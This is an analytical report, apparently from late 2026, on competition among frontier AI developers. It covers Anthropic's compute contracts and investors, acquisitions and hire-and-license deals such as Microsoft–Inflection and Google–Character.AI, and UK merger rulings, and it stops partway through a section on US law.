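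Anthropic owes the three cloud providers minimum payments even if it needs less compute than it expected. In total, it has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, some running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its customers have committed to far less. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave at short notice.

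Custom chips make it harder for Anthropic to switch cloud providers. It could rent Nvidia's chips from many companies, but Amazon designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses in Amazon's cloud, and Google designs its own processors, called TPUs. Software tuned for one kind of chip needs work before it runs well on another. Amazon says that its chip engineers and Anthropic's talk almost daily, partly about the design of future chips. This gives Anthropic some influence over Amazon's chips, but also a reason to keep using them.

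The cloud providers also bring Anthropic customers. Sales through their online marketplaces produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A provider that wanted to favour its own model could promote Claude less. Customers could still buy Claude from another cloud, but many prefer the one they already use.

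The contracts with SpaceX gave Anthropic a large amount of compute quickly and look like the least restrictive, but SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, can also cancel them on 90 days' notice. At full capacity they would cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year, more than its average minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly value of the contracts at 63% of SpaceX's revenue, which gives SpaceX a strong reason not to cancel.

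### What keeps it free

No single supplier could stop Anthropic from training models. If one withdrew and Anthropic lost half its compute, it would be about two months behind where it would otherwise have been, given the rates of improvement in compute and methods assumed earlier for followers (fivefold and tenfold a year, respectively). That delay would matter because leads in the industry last only a few months, and Anthropic would have to turn customers away to protect its research. OpenAI was more exposed in 2022, when it could have lost nearly all its compute if Microsoft, its only supplier, had withdrawn.

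Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building software that divides work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It is also setting up data centres outside the big clouds, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Other companies will provide the buildings and power and run the sites, so Anthropic will still depend on suppliers. Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that its current suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans. Landlords that don't build AI models have less reason to do either.

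Anthropic's largest suppliers have little formal power over it. Shortly before its public offering, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, but both hold mainly shares that normally carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects most of the board. If Amazon sold its shares to an unconnected buyer, the shares would usually gain votes, but the founders could still outvote the buyer.

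The agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of the shares and Google to 14.99%. But each investor can waive its own limit, and Amazon's projected stake was already above 12%, so the limits give Anthropic little protection.

Amazon may have power over Anthropic even without votes, since votes were never Microsoft's main source of power over OpenAI. Amazon's financial stake may matter more. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum it will collect from Anthropic over ten years. Using its contracts to seriously harm Anthropic would destroy much of that investment. A smaller threat, such as delivering new chips late unless Anthropic accepted a higher price, would do much less damage to the investment and is harder to rule out.

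### Who owns part of both rivals

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, although it already owned a large part of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds stakes in competing companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia also own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, does too, according to EnterpriseAM.

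Many financial investors have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* counts about 90 with stakes in both, including Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund. They make up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reports that start-up investors once avoided backing direct competitors. The two developers now need so much money that few large investors are left who have backed neither.

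The number of shared investors is a poor measure of their influence, because some hold tiny stakes and others own much more of one rival than another. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, while Siegler, a technology writer, estimated its stake in Anthropic at 1.3% in early 2026. If profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Microsoft would lose about 20 times as much on its OpenAI stake as it gained on its Anthropic stake. As an owner, it has almost as much reason to want OpenAI to win as if it had no stake in Anthropic.

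### Why shared owners might soften competition

Suppose Anthropic could earn another $100 million by cutting its prices, but OpenAI would lose $400 million because some of its customers would leave and it would have to charge the rest less. An investor with 14.7% of Anthropic and no stake in OpenAI would gain $14.7 million. With that stake and 5% of OpenAI, Amazon would lose $20 million on OpenAI and be $5.3 million worse off overall, so it would prefer that Anthropic not cut its prices.

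In the standard theory, a company's managers maximise its own profit plus a fraction κ of its rival's. If investor *i* has influence *v*ᵢ over the company and owns shares *a*ᵢ of it and *b*ᵢ of the rival, then

κ = (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …) / (v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …).

If two companies share no owners, κ is zero and they compete normally. If every investor owned the same percentage of both, κ would be 1 and the two would behave like a single company. Investors needn't give orders for this to happen. They might never push managers to start a price war, or they might approve pay that doesn't reward managers for beating a rival.

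The theory depends on influence as well as ownership. If Amazon alone decided what Anthropic did, κ in the example would be 5/14.7, or 0.34. If influence comes only from votes, Amazon has almost none, so its OpenAI stake should make almost no difference to Anthropic's prices. But a company may listen to a shareholder that supplies its chips even if that shareholder can't vote.

Evidence from other industries is disputed. US airlines often had the same large fund managers among their shareholders, and *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that this made fares on the average route 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the data and found that the link with fares came from the airlines' market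 shares, which the original measure had combined with ownership. A 2021 study of breakfast cereals by Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson found that prices fitted ordinary competition better than the theory that shared owners weaken it.

There is no clear sign that shared investors have softened competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Prices have kept falling, and Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute bill rose by 77% while its revenue rose by 47%, which suggests it is still competing hard. But costs have fallen too, and prices might have fallen further if the two companies had no investors in common. Researchers can study the effects of common ownership among airlines by comparing thousands of routes where it varies, but there are too few frontier developers for a similar test.

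A shared owner that also sells compute may even intensify competition between developers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of signed contracts between Amazon and the two developers. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion minimum leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI, nearly three times what Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI. Amazon benefits if both developers keep training bigger models, so it has reason to keep both in business. Shared ownership would matter more if the two considered merging, because investors with similar stakes in each would care less about which company got the better price.

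### When an investor's money comes back

In Amazon's deals with the two developers, as in Microsoft's with OpenAI, part of the investment comes back to the investor as cloud purchases. Critics worry that this circular financing makes demand for AI look stronger than it is.

Broadcom, which makes and leases AI chips, will provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion in credit, which Anthropic can use only to cover the rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that no cash changes hands. Interest at 9% a year is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic can use the chips now and pay later, while Broadcom bears the risk that Anthropic never pays.

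The cloud deals are much less circular. Even if Amazon invests everything it has promised, its $33 billion total will equal 30% of the minimum Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's $5 billion equals 11% of what Anthropic must spend with Microsoft. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. Its revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7 times its compute bill, enough to cover compute but not all of its other costs.

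### If the funding stopped

Anthropic could last for some time without new investment. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It ended the quarter with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November, its first public share sale raised about $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

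Anthropic's compute bills will rise quickly. Of the $900.9 billion it has promised, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and about $381 billion more by the end of 2030. If its revenue stopped growing and its other costs stayed the same, it would have to draw about $34 billion from its reserves in the first year and about $80 billion a year after that, so the reserves would last a little over three years. If revenue fell by half, they would last a little over two. Cancelling the SpaceX contracts would make them last longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a growth rate it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

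OpenAI seems more exposed, although its accounts aren't public. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122%, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Even if Amazon paid all of its $50 billion, the money would cover less than two years of losses at that rate. The figures are unaudited and OpenAI's sales may have grown a lot since, but it clearly needed outside money more than Anthropic did. AIStockWire also counts $730 billion of OpenAI compute contracts, most of which have no published cancellation terms.

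Money from suppliers may be hardest to get when a developer needs it most. Google can postpone part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon pays in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones, and its offer expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, around May 2029. A loss of confidence would probably also affect both developers at once, because so many investors own stakes in both.

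The largest cloud providers could survive such a collapse. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's commitments are worth 1.5% of Amazon's yearly revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of that of Alphabet, Google's parent. For Nscale, a small data-centre company, the figure is about 23 times its revenue. The strongest suppliers could therefore rescue a developer that couldn't pay, perhaps by taking more shares or buying it outright. Anthropic's founders and its trust could refuse a rescue while the company still had money, but its creditors would have much more say if it ran out.

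## Do acquisitions remove rivals faster than new ones appear?

As of December 2026, acquisitions had not removed frontier developers faster than new ones appeared. Since 2023, large companies have bought several AI developers or hired away their leaders, but none of the best-known deals stopped a frontier developer from training its own models. In that time, three new companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, built models close to the best. All three were founded in 2023, when a leading model cost far less to train, and it is too early to judge most of the companies founded since.

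How an acquisition affects competition depends on what would have happened without it. Buying a successful frontier developer removes a rival, but buying one that was about to fail reduces competition very little. A purchase that helps a weak developer catch up can increase the competition the leaders face.

### Google's merger of its own laboratories

In April 2023 Google combined its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into one unit called Google DeepMind. Google Brain was a team within Google Research. DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web, and had since operated as a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet.

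The merger came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alba and Love (2023) described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a single team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind and would lead the new unit, told staff in a published note (Google DeepMind, 2023) that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how they made decisions. Managers came from both groups, and a new scientific board oversaw the unit's research. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist. The first joint project, which became Gemini, was a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

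The merger did not reduce the number of independent developers, because Alphabet already owned both groups. But Google no longer had two groups, under different leaders, that might each try to build a frontier model. Two groups can test different ideas, but they have to share the chips. At the rates of progress assumed earlier for followers, a group with half of Google's AI compute would be about two months behind a group with all of it. Two months is a modest delay to accept for more variety, but it is a large part of a typical lead.

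Google's record since the merger is mixed. It looked like the industry's winner in late 2025, but Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that by August 2026 its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was well behind schedule. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, who jointly led work on Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. By December, Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models. Nobody knows how the two groups would have done separately, and Google's spending on compute rose enormously over the same years, so the successes and delays are weak evidence of the merger's effects.

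Google DeepMind has moved closer to its parent company. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Google employees who objected to an April agreement letting the Pentagon use the company's technology could not stop it, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several said they had resigned over it.

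### How Microsoft took over Inflection's team

Inflection was a much clearer loss of an independent developer. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who was then on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI. It trained its own models and offered a free chatbot, Pi, as a friendly companion. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation. Microsoft was an investor and had also given it a line of credit.

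In March 2024 Microsoft took on most of the company's staff without buying the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the arrangement. The published version leaves out the sums, but Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* gives the main ones. The deal had five parts:

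1. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, which numbered about 70. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
2. Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which let it sell access to Inflection's model through Azure.
3. It paid another $33 million for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
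4. It increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how the company could use the money.
5. It agreed that some of the engineers it had hired would give Inflection technical help for a transition period.

Inflection's investors got their money back with a small profit. Those from the first funding round were to receive $1.50 for every dollar they had put in, and those from the 2023 round $1.10. Inflection expected to pay out $380 million, according to a document that Fast Company saw. At those rates, that would repay at most about $345 million of investment, far less than the company had raised. The published figures don't show how the rest was repaid. Inflection also planned to use cash it already held, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, and some investors may have accepted other terms.

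The staff who moved got jobs at a company that could afford to continue their work. Microsoft didn't disclose their pay, but Suleyman's included shares he would receive over ten years, which gave him a reason to stay. A source told Fast Company that the deal probably cost Microsoft more than $1 billion, including pay.

If the $380 million came entirely from Microsoft's payments, the remaining company kept about $273 million, along with Pi and the right to license its models to others. But it no longer had the team that built them, and it asked its cloud provider, CoreWeave, for a partial refund, the South China Morning Post reported. A new chief executive, Sean White, turned to business customers and put less emphasis on superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). Inflection has since returned to consumer products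 as well, TheNote reports.

Inflection seems to have been a capable developer with a failing business. The CMA, which cleared the deal, found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was broadly as accurate as many of its competitors. But Pi had a very small share of UK visits to chatbots, and Inflection had been unable to increase its user numbers much or sustain them. mhdempsey's *Bitter Lessons From HALO'd Companies* attributes the failure to a lack of scale, since even the 22,000 H100s that Inflection planned to use were not going to be enough.

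Microsoft wanted people who knew how to build models. It told the CMA that it had no interest in buying all of Inflection, because it already had a chatbot and didn't need Pi's users or brand. Two years later it was building its own frontier models. If those models succeed, the deal will have replaced a struggling independent developer with a rich one, though one that owns more than a quarter of OpenAI.

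### Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf

Amazon made a similar deal in 2024 with Adept, a start-up that built AI agents. Amazon hired the chief executive and other key employees and licensed Adept's systems and datasets, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*.

Google's deal with Character.AI that August was much larger. Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer at Google, and Daniel De Freitas had left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. Its chatbots imitated real or fictional people. Google paid $2.7 billion to rehire both founders and license some of the company's technology, Fortune (2026) reported. Character.AI then largely gave up building large language models, its interim chief executive told the *Financial Times*, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. The company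 kept its name, app and millions of users, but it had largely stopped competing as a model developer.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one buyer bid just over $32 million at auction for the app, brand and models, and Disney bid $20 million for a non-exclusive licence and some legal claims. Together, the bids came to about 2% of what Google had paid two years earlier. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

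Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, argues that Google "gutted the company" by taking its founders and several of its best people. That probably weakened Character.AI, but it might have failed anyway. Families sued it over self-harm and suicides among young users, and Siegler acknowledges that safety problems began before the deal. The company was also still losing a lot of money, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

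Google didn't keep Shazeer either. He left for OpenAI in 2026, after less than two years. Siegler therefore calls Google's deal a complete failure, which seems too harsh, because Gemini did well while Shazeer was helping to lead it. But the case does show a limit to consolidation by hiring, since a researcher, unlike a data centre, can resign and join a competitor.

OpenAI offered $3 billion for Windsurf, which made software for AI-assisted programming. In July 2025, hours after that offer expired, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 engineers, according to rokosbas's *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*. Cognition, another start-up that makes AI coding tools, then agreed to buy the rest of the company, Tech Brew (2025) reported. An independent company disappeared, but its technology and staff went to two of OpenAI's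 competitors instead of all going to OpenAI.

The biggest hire-and-license deals involved suppliers, not rival model developers. Briefly's *Loyalty Is Dead in Silicon Valley* lists a $20 billion deal between Nvidia and Groq, which makes technology for running models, and Meta's investment of more than $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Meta put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its superintelligence unit, and by May 2026 its best model was close to the frontier. If hiring Wang helped Meta get there, the deal increased competition at the frontier, but Meta was also spending heavily on chips and researchers.

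### SpaceX's purchase of xAI and Cursor

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk already ran both companies, so the merger had little effect on who decided what xAI would train, but SpaceX now paid for it. A few months later, SpaceX sold shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, which gave it far more money for AI than xAI could easily have raised alone.

xAI needed the help. It had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, and it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in programming tools, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. Musk had been moving people from other companies and projects to fill the gaps. SpaceX's accounts for 2025, revised to include xAI, showed a net loss of $4.94 billion.

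Two trading days after its stock market debut, SpaceX said it would buy Anysphere, which makes the programming assistant Cursor, for $60 billion in stock. It expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter of 2026. Cursor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of April, up from $2 billion in February, so the price was about 20 times annualised revenue. More than 3,000 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year.

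Cursor had started to build its own models but relied mainly on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sold competing programming tools. Through the purchase, Cursor would gain plenty of chips, and xAI would gain engineers, customers and a well-known product. The two were already training a model together. If that model is good, the deal will have made a weak frontier developer stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic could also lose sales, because SpaceX will have a reason to steer Cursor's customers towards its own model even if it isn't the best available.

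SpaceX also has a reason to compete less. At full capacity, its contracts to supply Anthropic with compute would bring in more than 12 times Cursor's annualised revenue in April, but SpaceX can't train its own models on chips it rents to Anthropic. A separate xAI would have had the same incentive, but no other business to rely on if it stopped developing models. SpaceX could stop developing frontier models and remain a very large company, which would remove a competitor without any merger to review.

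### AMD's agreement to buy World Labs

Fei-Fei Li, who created a dataset that helped start modern AI, founded World Labs in 2024 to develop world models, which generate interactive three-dimensional environments. A robot can practise in a virtual factory, for example, before it works in a real one. In September 2026 the chip designer AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock, according to *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026). That was 64% more than investors had valued it at seven months earlier, so AMD was not rescuing a failing company.

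AMD's purchase of World Labs doesn't change the number of frontier developers of general-purpose models, because World Labs wasn't one. It does remove an independent specialist that might have grown into a broader competitor. World Labs' co-founder, Fei-Fei Li, is to become chief scientist at AMD, one of Nvidia's main rivals, and AMD hopes her team's knowledge of models will help it design better chips. The purchase could therefore reduce competition among model developers a little and increase it among their suppliers. AMD expected to complete it by the end of the year.

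### New companies founded by departing staff

Large AI companies also create rivals when people leave them to start new companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. Both companies had frontier models within about three years. Inflection, Character.AI and Adept also had founders from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, but each lost its chief executive to a larger company within three years of starting.

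Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. In December it announced in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and had a team of 43. Its agents had already run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve its models and other systems. Dean wrote that productivity per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere, but he didn't say how they measured it.

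If that figure is even roughly right, a small team might need much less money to catch up than earlier entrants did. Otherwise, $1.2 billion won't last long. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 11 days in the third quarter of 2026. But Discovery Loop may not need to train a leading general-purpose model if customers want its research tools.

It isn't fully independent of Google either. Alphabet is an investor and supplies its cloud computing, according to Nolan, so Google still has a financial interest in the success of the four researchers it lost, who were among its best known. The arrangement resembles the one Microsoft had with OpenAI, but it is much smaller and there is no public sign that it is exclusive.

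Other researchers have made similar moves. Tim Rocktäschel, who worked at Google DeepMind, was reportedly raising up to $1 billion for a company called Recursive Superintelligence, according to Daily AI Bites. It also reports that, as of an unspecified date in 2026, investors had put $18.8 billion that year into AI start-ups founded since the start of 2025. That is a lot for new companies, but less than Anthropic alone would spend on compute in six months at its third-quarter rate.

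New companies can lose researchers as quickly as they hired them. In early 2026 OpenAI rehired several people who had left for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They had been gone for less than two years, according to Briefly. Rehiring a few people one at a time needs no licence or waiver, and few outsiders would count it as consolidation.

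Hire-and-license deals may even encourage people to start AI companies, by reducing what investors lose when one fails. Suppose a start-up will either return 20 times its investors' money or fail, and investors want an average of $2 back for each dollar. If a failure returns nothing, they need a 10% chance of success. If they expect a large company to take over the team in a deal that returns $1.10 per dollar, as Microsoft's did for Inflection's later investors, they need a chance of just under 5%. Investors would therefore fund more companies, but some would exist mainly to be bought.

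### Exits and entries since 2023

The table compares the best-known entries and exits among companies that set out to train their own large AI models as separate businesses. An entry is a company founded in 2023 or later. An exit is a company that another company has bought or agreed to buy, or that lost its leaders in a hire-and-license deal. The table excludes Google Brain and DeepMind, because they already had the same owner, and Cursor and Windsurf, because they started as makers of programming tools.

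| Company | Entry | Exit | Has it come close to the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Before 2023 | 2024, deal with Microsoft | Arguably, in early 2024 |
| Adept | Before 2023 | 2024, deal with Amazon | Not established |
| Character.AI | Before 2023 | 2024, deal with Google | Not established |
| xAI | 2023 | 2026, merger with SpaceX | Yes, by late 2024 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | None | Yes, by late 2024 |
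| Moonshot | 2023 | None | Yes, by early 2026 |
| World Labs | 2024 | 2026, sale to AMD agreed | No, it builds world models |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | None known | Not by May 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | None | Too new to judge |

The table has six entries and five exits. Among companies that came close to the best models, three entered and one or two exited, depending on how one judges Inflection. xAI is the definite exit, though it still trains models under its new owner. So the frontier gained more developers than it lost. Two of the three entrants are Chinese. American deals don't directly affect those two, and the result is less reassuring for an American who wants several domestic suppliers.

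The totals of six and five mean little by themselves, because many smaller start-ups are missing and adding a few could easily reverse the order. The table also treats every exit alike, even though World Labs was rising quickly in value and Inflection was losing the competition for users when Microsoft made its offer.

A table like this also can't include rivals that never had time to develop. Suppose that large companies buy ten promising start-ups, each with a 5% chance of reaching the frontier. The purchases remove no existing frontier developer, but there was a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would have become one. This is the best argument for worrying about purchases of small companies, and it applies more to World Labs than to Character.AI, which had to compete with much richer developers before it gave up.

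The ages of the leading developers are more worrying than the numbers of companies founded and acquired. Of the seven developers within ten points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2026, the youngest, Moonshot, was three years old. The frontier may have become too expensive for newcomers, or they may need more time, since Anthropic and Moonshot each took about three years to get there. On that schedule, companies founded in 2024 should reach the frontier during 2027, and Discovery Loop in the second half of 2029. If no company founded after 2023 has come close by then, new entry will no longer be a good reason to expect competition to last.

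## What competition law has done about AI deals and joint slowdowns

As of December 2026, no competition authority is known to have blocked or undone a deal between AI developers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which has published some of the most detailed rulings, let all five deals described here stand. Competition law may matter more when developers make agreements with each other. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American laboratories publicly backed a joint slowdown, and some of their customers sued.

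### When influence counts as a merger

If one company buys all of another, nobody doubts that they have merged. Partnerships are harder to judge because the developer keeps its own managers and most of its shareholders. UK law recognises three levels of control, which the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing some of its plans.
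- **De facto control** is the ability to decide that policy without a controlling interest.
- **Legal control** comes from a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.

"Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control or moves the investor up from one level to the next.

An investor can gain material influence over a company in several ways, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). A British company needs 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, so an investor with more than 25% can block one. A smaller stake may be enough if some shareholders don't vote. For example, if holders of a quarter of the votes don't take part, a 20% stake becomes 26.7% of the votes cast. Board seats, supply contracts and loans can also give material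 influence. A lender that owns no shares might have material influence if it could threaten to withdraw its money over a decision it disliked. The test can therefore cover a developer that depends on its cloud provider.

The CMA also needs a large enough link to the UK. In 2024 the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least a quarter of some product. The CMA has four months to act on a completed deal, starting when the merger happens or when it learns the important facts, whichever is later.

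| Deal | Ruling | Did the investor gain control? | Why the CMA took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | 2024 | No | The agreements didn't make Mistral dependent |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Possibly | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had no material influence |
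| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence, but since 2019 | It had not risen to de facto control |

The reason for the Mistral ruling comes from Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024).

### Hiring a team can be a merger

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger even though Microsoft bought no shares in the company. UK merger law covers the acquisition of an "enterprise", which can be a group of employees and their know-how if they can carry on the business. Almost all of Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft, and a licence let them continue their earlier plans. The CMA added that hiring a team with the right knowledge might be enough even without a licence.

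The CMA reached the 25% threshold by counting ChatGPT as a Microsoft product, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added less than five percentage points to Microsoft's share. The CMA cleared the deal, finding that competitors could easily copy the features Inflection was developing. None of the potential business customers it consulted could name a feature that made Inflection's model more attractive than those of established rivals.

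Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded in November 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger, but couldn't review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany. The European Commission also considered it a merger. Inflection's sales were too small for an ordinary EU review, so seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled in another case that countries can't refer mergers to the Commission if they have no power to review them themselves.

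A hire-and-license deal can fall under European merger law even if nobody buys the company. The law's bigger gap is for companies with few sales, and a young developer may have very few while it trains its first good model.

### Anthropic and its two largest backers

The CMA saw reason to think that Amazon might have material influence over Anthropic through their partnership, according to Data Phoenix's *The UK's CMA closed its investigation on the Alphabet Google Anthropic partnership*. The CMA didn't have to decide whether it did, because the two companies met neither the turnover threshold nor the share-of-supply threshold.

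The CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had only non-voting shares and no seat on Anthropic's board, and its agreements to supply compute and distribute Claude were not exclusive. Google also had a right to advise Anthropic's managers on important business decisions, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Google and Anthropic first signed the letter containing Google's rights in October 2022, but the CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

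Anthropic was much smaller at the time of both rulings. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, UK sales would exceed £70 million if they made up 0.13% of the total, so the turnover test would no longer protect a new deal from review. But if Amazon already had material influence in 2024, the CMA might now have to show that Amazon had gained de facto control, a difficulty it also faced with Microsoft.

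### Why the CMA couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not thought the 2019 deal worth investigating, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time the partnership became important, the deadline for reviewing that deal had passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control of OpenAI.

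The CMA began looking for evidence of this in December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. It found that Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the letter that put pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors only through Altman, and those views weren't decisive.

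Other evidence suggested that Microsoft had considerable power over OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft didn't even have material influence over it, but by September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. The published ruling leaves out the details.

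The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but couldn't decide OpenAI's policy, partly because OpenAI had found new investors and could now use other suppliers of compute. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, 15 months after the CMA first asked for comments.

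Microsoft had given up part of its exclusivity only six weeks before that. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* suggests that the companies may have changed their partnership partly in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA helped make OpenAI more independent without ruling against Microsoft. However, OpenAI's need for more servers would also explain the change.

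The ruling was not a finding that the partnership was good for competition. It mainly shows that such deals are hard to review at the right time. If an authority waits until a partnership is important, the investor may have gained its influence too long ago for a review, but if the authority acts early, it has to predict which small laboratory will matter.

### American inquiries and the problem of undoing a deal

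In the US, the Clayton Act forbids buying any part of a company's shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. But companies generally have to notify the authorities only of large purchases of shares or assets, and hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't require notification.

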